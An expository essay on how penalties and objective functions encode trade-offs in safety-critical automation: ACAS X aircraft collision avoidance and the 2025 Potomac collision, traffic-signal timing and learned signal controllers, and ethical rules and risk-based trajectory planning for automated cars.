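The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive ones that order a climb or descent. This was because the penalties for a gentle instruction to level off and an order to change direction had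 been similar. The team therefore raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The final version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system, 36 would happen with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. These totals include near mid-air collisions that the systems themselves cause, about 16 for TCAS and 8 for ACAS X.

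Disruptive alerts fell by 28%. Total alerts fell by 59% according to the study's abstract and summary table, but by 50% according to its main text. The study also gives two figures for the fall in reversals, 65% and 68%. Orders to strengthen an advisory rose by 6%, because ACAS X tends to begin with a gentle instruction and strengthen it if necessary, whereas TCAS often begins with a strong one and then relaxes it.

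The size of the safety gain depends on the test. In an article a year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported a risk ratio of 8.96% for TCAS, although the system had not changed. Later FAA studies found that ACAS Xa, the airliner version, improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The smaller safety gain may mean that designers traded some of it for fewer alerts, or only that the tests differed.

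The team could tune the costs without first agreeing on how many extra alerts are acceptable to save one life. Its target was to match or beat TCAS on every measure, and a system that is safer and gives fewer alerts is better under almost any weighting of the two. This approach works only while both can still be improved together. After that, somebody has to choose between them, and Katz and colleagues suggest using elicitation to find the balance that regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations want.

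### A procedure missing from the model

Well-chosen penalties can't make up for a model that leaves something out. In the 2012 article, an early version of ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 2,783 more when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. Two aircraft on such approaches may fly side by side, less than 4,300 feet apart, and are safe as long as each keeps to its own path. The engineers had left these approaches out of the model because they pose little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The software therefore could not take into account that the neighbouring aircraft was meant to stay on its own side.

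The designers made a separate table for these approaches, in a variant called ACAS Xo, because a higher penalty for all alerts would have reduced them here but also suppressed useful ones everywhere else. The pilots select the aircraft beside them, and the software applies the special table to that aircraft and the ordinary table to all others. This is a practical way to handle trade-offs that change with circumstances, but designers have to identify the circumstance and pilots have to indicate when it applies.

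Simulations can also miss rare failures because they only sample the possible encounters. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that satisfies stated assumptions. Katz and colleagues describe applying it to neural networks trained to reproduce the ACAS X table in less memory. A proof tool can check, for instance, that the network always advises climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Such a proof can rule out a dangerous error in the network, but it does not establish that pilots will behave as assumed or that 0.0025 is the right penalty for an alert.

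### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The jet had TCAS, which issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. Airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and these pilots were busy with the landing. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

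TCAS never issued a resolution advisory, because it blocks these advisories once a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as designed but was ineffective, partly because of this limit. It believes the crew would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory, which might have prevented the collision.

The limit exists to reduce needless alerts. When engineers developed TCAS, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders, the radio units that identify aircraft, can report whether an aircraft is on the ground. Software could now use this information to screen out many of these alerts, but the limit has not been lowered.

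In the accident investigators' simulation, ACAS X gave a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. But Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB, points out that ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits for resolution advisories as TCAS. The 2013 research version also had these limits, as an infinite penalty on any advisory below 900 feet in descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. The designers replaced the old rules with a calculation of risk, but they did not apply it at the low altitudes where this collision happened.

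If an advisory carries an infinite penalty, the system will never issue it, even when a collision is certain. A large but finite penalty would suppress most alerts near the runway but allow one when the danger was extreme. There is a good case for never telling pilots to descend when they are close to the ground. The case for banning climb advisories there is weaker, although a needless one could make a crew abandon a safe landing.

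When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Regulators would also need to know how many more needless alerts crews would receive during landing. The risk fell by more than 50% in another simulation, in which the jet's limits were unchanged but the helicopter had ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X still under development. Katz and colleagues, several of whom helped develop ACAS X, also see the accident as evidence that ACAS Xr is needed.

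No airline was using ACAS Xa when the NTSB published its report in January 2026, more than seven years after standards bodies completed the specification. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they couldn't certify for Europe. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that the NTSB recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X. The NTSB also wants aircraft to receive other aircraft's position broadcasts, which ACAS X uses to track them. In September, Ryan's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reported that the board had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations, including the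 one on requiring this equipment.

The accident also shows why designers worry about needless alerts. The control tower's own conflict alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half-hour before the collision. The NTSB cites research estimates that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance, and warns that frequent false alarms can make controllers respond poorly to real ones. The controller responded to the real alarm before the collision about six seconds after it began.

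Needless alerts are harder to define. The ACAS X team treated alerts during normal, legal procedures as a fault and cut alerts between aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically by 67%. Near the Washington airport, pilots could legally keep clear of each other by sight, with no minimum distance. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes there came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times. By the ACAS X team's standard, alerts in those encounters would have been needless. After the collision, the NTSB concluded that relying on sight to separate aircraft there had posed an unacceptable risk.

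## Traffic signals: delay, pedestrians and crash risk

People at a road junction have competing interests, unlike people aboard two converging aircraft, who all want the same thing from a collision-avoidance system. Every second of green on one road is a second of red on the road that crosses it, so the software that times the signals determines who waits. Its settings also affect how likely people are to crash.

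A signal repeats a sequence of phases, each of which gives green to movements that do not conflict. Engineers can change the length of the cycle, each phase's share of it, and the offset between one junction's green and the next. A well-chosen offset lets a group of cars meet a series of greens, called a "green wave". Fixed-time signals follow a plan set in advance. Actuated signals lengthen or skip phases when detectors register traffic, and adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS adjust many junctions together as traffic changes.

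### Weighing delay against stops

Engineers have used a program called TRANSYT since the 1960s to prepare signal plans. TRL Software's *TRANSYT Main Features* describes its objective function, the performance index, as an economic cost based on stops and delays. SCOOT uses a similar index, calculated from the delays and stops it predicts on each approach to a junction. In simplified form:

Performance index = Σ ( *a* × *D* + *b* × *S* )

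Here *D* is the total delay on one approach, *S* is the number of vehicles that stop there, and *a* and *b* are weights. The software searches for the timings that minimize the sum over all approaches. Stops have their own term because braking and pulling away burn fuel and irritate drivers even when the wait is short.

Suppose 100 cars lose an average of 12 seconds each under one signal plan, and 60 of them stop. Under another plan, they lose an average of 15 seconds each, and 40 stop. The second plan adds 300 seconds of total delay and removes 20 stops, so it is better only if avoiding a stop is worth more than 15 seconds of delay.

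The index also depends on what the engineers count. In the example below, one road gets the next green and the other waits another 20 seconds. Pedestrians cross the main road while the side street has its green.

| | Main road | Side street |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 12 cars | 3 cars and a bus |
| People in vehicles | 15 | 44 |
| Pedestrians | 0 | 10 |
| Cost of waiting, counting vehicles | 240 vehicle-seconds | 80 vehicle-seconds |
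| Cost of waiting, counting people | 300 person-seconds | 1,080 person-seconds |

When the main road has more vehicles but the side street has more people, an index that counts vehicles gives the green to the main road. Engineers can correct for this by giving more weight to approaches with many buses, but they have to think of it, and the weights still leave out pedestrians, who are not on any vehicle approach.

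In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), Zhang, Nassir and colleagues simulated three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. Under one fixed-time plan, calculated from vehicle volumes alone, the average off-peak delay was 317 seconds for pedestrians and 166 seconds for vehicles. In near-saturated traffic, coordinating the signals into a green wave cut the average vehicle's delay by 29 seconds but raised the average pedestrian's wait from 272 seconds to 604. Waits of five or ten minutes would be extraordinary on a real street, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

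### The yellow light as a constraint

Delay and stops do not measure danger. An optimiser that could alter every part of the cycle would remove the yellow light, because yellow takes time that could be green. Engineers prevent this by fixing the length of the yellow and letting the software divide only the rest of the cycle.

The usual formula for the yellow comes from a 1960 paper by Gazis, Herman and Maradudin. A driver approaching at 45 mph covers 66 feet per second. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at a comfortable 10 feet per second per second, the car travels 66 feet before braking and 66² ÷ 20 = 218 feet while braking, or 284 feet in all. Drivers further away than that when the yellow appears can stop. Those closer have to continue, and a driver exactly 284 feet away needs 284 ÷ 66 = 4.3 seconds to reach the stop line. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration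 *a*, on a level road:

Yellow = ( *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* ) ÷ *v* = *t* + *v* / 2*a*

If the yellow lasted only 3.3 seconds, a car at this speed would cover 218 feet before the red. Drivers between 218 and 284 feet from the line could neither stop comfortably nor reach it before the red, which the formula is meant to prevent.

It also contains a choice about which drivers to protect. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Traffic Engineering Guidelines and Processes* (2018) uses the same reaction time and braking rate and recommends yellows of between 3 and 6 seconds. Some agencies assume gentler braking where there are many heavy vehicles. A braking rate of 8 feet per second per second would make the yellow at 45 mph 5.1 seconds long. A longer yellow is not automatically safer, because drivers may treat one that is too long as an extension of the green, as the US Federal Highway Administration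 (FHWA) warns.

Engineers disagree about how to calculate yellow times for turning traffic. *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023), a review for the FHWA, compares five methods for drivers who approach a left turn at 45 mph and slow to 20 mph. The recommended yellow times range from 3.4 to 6.1 seconds, mainly because the methods use different assumptions about when drivers begin to slow down and how hard they brake. The review found that these assumptions were based largely on judgement, with little field data to support them.

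Pedestrians also need a minimum time. US practice is generally to show the walk signal for at least 7 seconds, then allow enough time for somebody who has just stepped off the kerb to cross at 3.5 feet per second. On a road 70 feet wide, the total is 7 + 20 = 27 seconds. The main road must stay red for about that long whenever somebody asks to cross, even if the side street has only two cars to clear. A person who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs 28 seconds for the crossing alone, so if they set off late in the walk signal, they will still be in the road when the time runs out. Allowing more time for slower walkers would protect them but keep everyone on the main road waiting longer.

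### One more second of all-red

After the yellow, many signals show red in every direction for a second or two so that late cars can clear the junction. Nobody has a green light during this time, so it is possible to estimate how much delay a little more safety adds.

In *Evaluation of Safety Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) studied 14 urban intersections in California and Maryland where engineers had lengthened the all-red interval by an average of 1.1 seconds, and found that crashes fell by 20.2%. According to *Increase all red clearance interval* (2012), an entry in the CMF Clearinghouse's database of crash studies, the intersections carried an average of 17,417 vehicles a day on the major road and 8,484 on the minor one. That is about 9.45 million vehicles a year per intersection.

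Cesme and colleagues give calculated delays for all-red periods of 0.5 and 5 seconds. For a signal with four phases, and assuming that delay rises evenly between those two points, one extra second costs:

| | Half of capacity | 90% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay per vehicle, from 4.5 more seconds of all-red | 1.1 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Extra delay per vehicle, from one more second | 0.24 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
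| Extra delay per year at the average junction | about 640 hours | about 3,700 hours |

At a junction with five crashes a year, a 20.2% reduction would prevent about one, while the extra second would add 640 to 3,700 hours of waiting. The true figure is probably nearer the lower one, because few junctions are close to capacity all day. If an hour is worth $20, the waiting costs roughly $13,000 to $74,000. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, the extra second would be worthwhile if one in 1,100 of the prevented crashes would have been fatal, or one in 190 at the higher cost, before counting any injuries or damage.

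The 20.2% is the weak point in this calculation. The all-red is supposed to prevent right-angle crashes, in which a late car hits one from the crossing road, but these fell by only 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. In another study that Cesme and colleagues review, researchers examined photographs of 63 crashes caused by red-light running. Of the 41 right-angle crashes, 40 happened more than five seconds into the red, when one more second of all-red would have made no difference. Most of the 22 left-turn crashes happened in the first few seconds, when it might have helped. In Minneapolis, the types of crash that an all-red might affect rose by about 30% at junctions where the city added one.

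The benefit may depend on how short the existing intervals are. Srinivasan and colleagues found that lengthening the yellow and all-red together reduced crashes by 27.2% where the total stayed below the recommended length, but by 7.8% where it went above. A 2002 study by Retting and Chapline, listed in CMF Clearinghouse's *Modify change plus clearance interval to ITE 1985 Proposed Recommended Practice*, found 37% fewer crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists after engineers retimed signals to follow a professional guideline. An extra second is therefore easiest to justify at junctions where the intervals are shorter than the formula recommends, since adding one everywhere would certainly increase delay for a doubtful safety gain.

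### Controllers that learn from a reward

In reinforcement learning, software learns to control simulated traffic by trial and error. After each decision the simulator returns a number, called the reward, and training gradually favours decisions that lead to a higher total. The reward is the controller's objective function, so it has to include every value that the designers have not already fixed as a constraint. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions and found that only two took pedestrians into account. About a quarter used only the length of vehicle queues.

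Queue length summed over time equals total delay, but it gives the same weight to a car that has waited five minutes as to one that has just stopped. Suppose a single car is waiting on a side street beside a busy main road. Letting it out would delay 15 cars by 12 seconds each, or 180 vehicle-seconds in total, while leaving it there adds one vehicle-second of delay every second. A controller with a planning horizon of less than three minutes therefore minimizes delay by keeping the car waiting. Three minutes later the calculation is the same, so the driver may wait until enough other cars join the queue to justify clearing it.

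Designers can avoid this by making a car count for more the longer it waits. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) does so by adding each lane's accumulated waiting time to its queue length in the reward. The researchers used this reward on an artificial grid of streets. For a simulation of Monaco, they dropped the protection against very long waits and used queue length alone, because waiting times on such uneven streets can make training unstable.

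*DeCoR* (2026), which plans pedestrian crossings and signal timings together, starts from a reward that penalizes the longest individual wait multiplied by the total queue. One pedestrian who has waited a long time can therefore outweigh a fairly long queue of cars. If ten people are waiting and one has been there for 90 seconds, the penalty is 900. If that person then crosses and the longest remaining wait is 20 seconds, the penalty falls to 180.

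Some rewards have an effect that is hard to see from the formula. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) proposes to penalise any increase in the total waiting time of the vehicles currently at a junction:

Reward = −( *W*ₜ₊₁ − *W*ₜ )

A car that waits 60 seconds adds 60 to the penalty. When it leaves, its 60 seconds drop out of *W* and the controller gets all 60 points back, so the net penalty is zero. The reward favours releasing the car sooner only because these controllers discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% a second, a 60-second wait leaves a net penalty of about 12 points and a 120-second wait about 34. The reward therefore happens to penalise one long wait more than two half as long, but how much more depends on the discount, which designers usually choose to make training work. The researchers plan to add separate terms for fairness.

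"Fairness" also has several meanings in traffic control. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), which adds fairness to existing adaptive systems instead of training a new one, lists earlier controllers that tried to equalise queue lengths, waiting times, or delay as a share of the whole journey. If two drivers each wait two minutes, one on a four-minute trip and the other on a forty-minute trip, their waiting times are equal, but the first driver's delay is ten times larger as a share of the journey.

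A controller that counted delay from earlier junctions would keep favouring main-road drivers who had already stopped several times over drivers arriving from side streets. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which simulated seven junctions in Atlanta, leaves out earlier delay for this reason. This protects side-street drivers, but a driver who has stopped at six red lights in a row gets no extra priority at the seventh junction.

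Zhang and colleagues use a simpler reward, in which the controller loses one point each second for every person delayed, whether on foot, in a car or on a bus. In the five traffic scenarios with the fullest results, the controller reduced total delay by 18% to 61% compared with the fixed-time plan based on vehicle volumes. Pedestrians waited 63 to 86 seconds on average. In the rush hour, another learned controller reduced the average pedestrian's wait from 72 seconds to 57 but increased the average vehicle's delay from 134 seconds to 238.

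The researchers call their method equitable because it gives each person equal weight, though people may still wait for different lengths of time. They suggest that the controller favours vehicles in some conditions because more people are in vehicles than on foot. Their proxy for delay is also rough. It counts a vehicle as delayed only below 5 km/h, so a bus moving at 6 km/h is treated as having no delay.

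Most of these designs handle safety through fixed rules rather than the reward. Zhang and colleagues fix the yellow at 3 seconds, the all-red at 2 and the minimum green at 10, and *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) also fixes the order of the phases. A few researchers add a safety term to the reward. This can discourage risky situations that no fixed rule covers, but enough saved time can outweigh it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) rewards efficiency, fairness and low collision risk together, though it controls automated vehicles at junctions rather than signals. Without a fairness term, an earlier controller left some vehicles waiting between 270 and 437 seconds. Penalising uneven queues sharply reduced the longest waits without making traffic less efficient overall.

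### Ambulances and buses

Emergency vehicles usually get nearly strict priority. An approaching ambulance transmits a request, and the controller leaves its normal sequence to give it a green as soon as possible, regardless of the delay to everyone else. US rules have long allowed the controller to cut a pedestrian signal below its minimum time for this purpose, but not to shorten the yellow or all-red intervals, which keep crossing traffic apart.

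Buses commonly get a weaker form of priority. The controller may hold a green for a few extra seconds or end a red early, sometimes only when the bus is late or full. This limits how much any one bus can delay other road users.

A reward that counts people instead of vehicles gives buses priority without a special rule, since a bus with 40 passengers counts as much as 32 cars carrying an average of 1.25 people each. But the same reward would count an ambulance with two paramedics and a patient as only three people, so urgency still needs a separate weight or rule.

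### Results on real streets

Nearly all the evidence for learned controllers comes from simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a learned controller at one simulated intersection cut delay by 11% to 32% compared with a well-tuned actuated signal, depending on the direction of travel. It also notes that such results are not yet conclusive, because many studies simplify how real signals work and few test controllers on traffic that differs from their training traffic.

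Boston uses AI more modestly. Google's Green Light project models traffic from Google Maps data and recommends changes to existing signal timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. It does not control the lights from moment to moment. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the project covered 114 intersections in the city by May 2025. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports an evaluation by the traffic-data company INRIX, which found an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed intersections. Delay fell by 24% at the best one.

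These gains are smaller than many from simulation, and they partly reflect how good the old timings were. In tests in Birmingham, Michigan, another retiming tool cut time at intersections by as much as 20% and stops by as much as 30%. Its developer, Liu, told Scientific American in *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that the improvement was large because the town had fixed-time lights based on outdated traffic counts. Boston also concentrated on congested places, some of which might have improved anyway.

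Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that about 20 cities participate. Boston's announcement gives figures for delay, stops and fuel but none for crashes or pedestrian waiting times, so readers cannot tell whether some of the time drivers saved came from longer waits for pedestrians.

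## Automated cars: rules about whose life is at risk

An automated car makes choices about risk whenever it moves. Giving a cyclist an extra half-metre of room makes the cyclist safer but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. Human drivers make these choices by habit, mostly without noticing, but engineers have to make them in advance for every car that runs their software. A road crash, unlike a mid-air collision, may endanger one side far more than the other, as when a car hits a pedestrian.

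Engineers could take the values for automated cars from official rules, public opinion, or a calculation of how much risk each possible path imposes on each person. Germany was among the first countries to write official rules.

### The German code

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives, a Catholic bishop and others. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced twenty rules. They require cars to drive defensively to prevent situations in which somebody must be hurt. If harm is unavoidable, human life comes before animals and property.

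The commission recognised that following this strict priority could injure many more people than it protected. For example, a car that swerves away from a pedestrian might hit a road tanker and cause an oil spill, or bring down a city's power grid. Software that consistently minimised injuries would have to predict such consequences, which no car could do. The commission kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it would work well in most cases.

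The code also forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A car that maximised quality-adjusted life years would hit a 75-year-old to spare a 25-year-old, and the code rules this out.

The commission had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should matter. In Rule 9, it prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The argument for such programming is that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Suppose a car must hit either a group of five people or one person standing alone, and six people are equally likely to be in any of those positions. Each of them has a 5 in 6 chance of being hit if the car is programmed to hit the group, and a 1 in 6 chance if it is programmed to hit the person alone. All six therefore have a reason to want the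 second program, including the one it will injure. The commission compares this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Defenders of the value of a statistical life make much the same argument about Broome's tunnel.

The commission accepts this reasoning only if the programming reduces everyone's risk "in equal measure", which it may not do on real roads. Cyclists usually travel alone, while cars often carry several people. If every such dilemma were between one cyclist and a car with four occupants, a rule that saved the larger number would always protect the occupants over the cyclist.

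The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It relied on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. The commission allowed that the answer might differ if everyone involved is already in danger. For example, a car that can't stop before it reaches three people might steer to hit only one of them, which is different from turning onto a pavement and hitting somebody who was safe. The commission's members could not agree on this point and recommended further study.

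The commission would not oblige passengers to give up their lives for others, but it also held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. These two principles conflict in one of its examples, in which a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. A human driver could choose to take that risk, but the commission was uneasy about a programmer making the choice for the passenger, even if most people would consider it the right one.

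### What the law left open

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the parts of the code that the commission had agreed on. According to the Library of Congress (2021), a car's accident-avoidance system must give the highest priority to human life and, if injury to people is unavoidable, must not weight them by personal characteristics. Parliament did not adopt the ban on offsetting victims against one another. The law does not require quantitative assessments, and CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, notes that it "does not explicitly prohibit" them.

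A Mercedes representative said that the company's automated cars would put their occupants' safety first, which gives passengers a reason to buy one. A German regulation of 2022 now forbids that priority. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it may not give those people's protection lower priority than the occupants'. The Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, publishes the regulation in its current form.

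This still leaves manufacturers a wide choice. Suppose a car must either hit and kill a pedestrian or drive into a wall and kill its two passengers. One manufacturer might put pedestrians first and program its car to hit the wall, while another might minimise deaths and program its car to hit the pedestrian. The second could argue that it does not rank pedestrians below passengers, because its car would hit the wall if there were two pedestrians and one passenger. Both designs seem to comply with the regulation.

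### Forty million answers

Public opinion is one possible way to fill such gaps. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made in an online game. Each player saw 13 accidents in which an automated car had to kill one of two groups. In one accident, the brakes fail, and the car can either continue, killing three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve, killing the man, woman and boy inside it.

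A single answer to that question reveals little, because the two groups differ in age, in whether they obeyed the signal and in whether they were in the car. The game therefore varied nine factors across millions of scenarios, and the researchers calculated the average effect of each. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. If one group or the other always dies, they spared the young about three times in four. Players had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

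These results support the German rule that puts people before animals, but conflict with the one against distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues warn governments that adopt the age rule to expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

The researchers also compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and found three clusters. Players in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. Players in a Southern cluster, mainly Latin American countries and France, had stronger preferences for the young and for women, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there are used to seeing others break rules without punishment.

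The sample is enormous, but it consists of people who chose to play, and the game gave them no neutral option. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), which put the same dilemmas to chatbots, notes that when researchers offered people a neutral option in similar dilemmas, many took it. Some players who spared the executive may not have wanted cars to consider social status at all.

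The results also do not provide rates for trading one group's lives against another's. Three players in four would spare a child rather than a pensioner, which shows how common the preference is but not how many pensioners' lives those players would give up for one child. A formula that combined age and numbers would have to include that ratio.

### When a majority decides

Critics often object that such dilemmas are rare. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare they are, since drivers who die can't report having faced one and survivors may not have noticed. They add that society needs an agreed answer however seldom it applies. That is a fair reply, but critics also object that cars rarely have the information the game gives its players. Players see exactly who will die on each path, while a real car has only probabilities, and the German commission observed in 2017 that no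 vehicle could yet reliably predict the consequences of a crash.

Small risks also add up to a lot of harm when many cars take them every day. If a million cars each overtake ten cyclists a day, and passing a little too close adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision each time, there will be on average one extra collision every day. Choosing the passing distance is therefore more important than deciding whether a car should hit a child or a pensioner, and a designer who copies the distance from an old manual has neglected it.

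Another objection is that a majority can be wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that, according to Awad, the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. But a group that included Awad and other members of the Moral Machine team also proposed using the data to automate decisions, and some researchers treat agreement with the players as a test of whether software behaves morally. The data do not justify either use. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that following the majority's intuitions may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities, while following each region's own intuitions may lead to moral relativism. The preference for executives over homeless people illustrates the first danger, since homeless people would bear the risk but probably had little influence on the result.

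Averaging people's views can favour the majority even when it is meant to be fair. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a method that learns a set of weights from each person's answers and averages the weights across people. Suppose 60% of people want a weight of 0.4 on sparing the young, 40% want 0.8, and answers can range from 0 to 1. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 0.56. But if the minority exaggerates and answers 1, the majority can answer 0, which brings the average to the 0.4 they wanted. In the paper's model, the majority prevailed in every case where people's strategies settled into a stable pattern of this kind.

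Awad and colleagues argue that people will refuse to buy automated cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they find the rules unacceptable. They do not claim that public opinion should decide the rules. The risk that people will reject the cars is a good reason for governments to study public opinion and explain any departure from it, but it does not make a popular rule right.

### Sharing risk among road users

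Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid choosing victims. Their software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user, and follows the path with the lowest cost. It then repeats the process at the next time step. The risk to a person is:

Risk = *p* × *H*

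Here *p* is the probability that the person will be in a collision, and *H* is the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The software estimates *p* by predicting where other road users will go. It estimates *H* mainly from how abruptly a collision would change the person's speed. When a car of mass *m*₁ hits a stationary person of mass *m*₂ at speed *v*, the change for the person is:

Δ*v* = *v* × *m*₁ ÷ ( *m*₁ + *m*₂ )

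If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. The researchers used American crash records to estimate the probability of serious injury from these changes in speed, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people on foot or bicycles.

They left out age and sex, as the German code requires. Leaving out age stops a car from sacrificing people because they are old, but the same impact is more likely to injure an 80-year-old seriously than a 20-year-old. A planner that ignores age therefore underestimates the danger to older people and doesn't give them extra room.

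The planner combines four principles in a weighted sum:

Risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × worst harm − *w*₁ × responsibility

The first term favours the path with the lowest total risk. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. Worst harm is the largest *H* that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The last term reduces the weight on people responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

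These principles can favour different paths. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist, and a car with one person in it is coming the other way. The automated car also carries one person. It can pass close to the cyclist, or pass wide and come nearer to the oncoming car. In this invented example, passing close brings a 1 in 1 million chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.6. Passing wide reduces that chance to 1 in 10 million but adds a 4 in 10 million chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.8 to each person in the two cars. Multiplying each probability by its harm gives the number of serious injuries to expect in a billion such manoeuvres:

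| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 600 | 60 |
| Risk to passenger | 0 | 320 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 320 |
| Total risk | **600** | 700 |
| Risk to the person most at risk | 600 | **320** |
| Average difference between people | 400 | **173** |
| Largest possible harm | **0.6** | 0.8 |

A planner that minimised total risk would pass close, putting all of the risk on the cyclist. One that protected the person most at risk would pass wide, although this would cause 100 more serious injuries per billion manoeuvres. Geisslinger and colleagues describe their worst-harm term as a way to prioritise the worst-off, but the term ignores probability, so here it favours passing close, which is worse for the cyclist.

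Setting all the weights to 1 does not give the three terms equal influence. The average risk and inequality terms together come to 600 per billion for passing close and 407 per billion for passing wide. The worst-harm term is 0.6 or 0.8, about a million times larger, so it alone determines the choice. The researchers allow for this by raising the worst harm to a power, which shrinks any number below 1. In this example, the power would have to be about 70 before the other two terms could change the choice. Equal weights are therefore no more neutral here than in the route planner, which valued an hour at $120 because somebody measured time in minutes.

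The responsibility term also has problems. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing an attacker. They intend the term to reduce the weight given to a responsible person's risk without ever making it negative. But their printed formula divides the total risk by the number of road users and does not divide the reduction. With three road users, each person's risk has a weight of one third, and a responsibility score of one half would turn it into minus one sixth. Those two terms would then reward the car for endangering that person. This is probably a misprint, but it shows that a small error in a formula can reverse the value it is meant to encode.

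The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, without the responsibility term and with equal weights on the other three. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner imposed much less risk on other road users than the selfish one, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, for a similar risk to its own car. In the simulated crashes, however, the two planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The result is encouraging about how the planner distributes predicted risk, but it is only weak evidence that fewer people would be hurt.

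### How much risk to accept for speed

The car in the example could also stay behind the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner includes lost time and passenger comfort in its total cost, so it may overtake despite the risk. If overtaking saves 20 seconds, a billion manoeuvres save about 5.6 million hours. If passing close causes 600 serious injuries, it saves about 9,300 hours per injury, while passing wide saves about 7,900. A planner that overtakes trades injuries for time at one of these rates. The American states that raised their speed limits accepted one death for every 125,000 hours saved.

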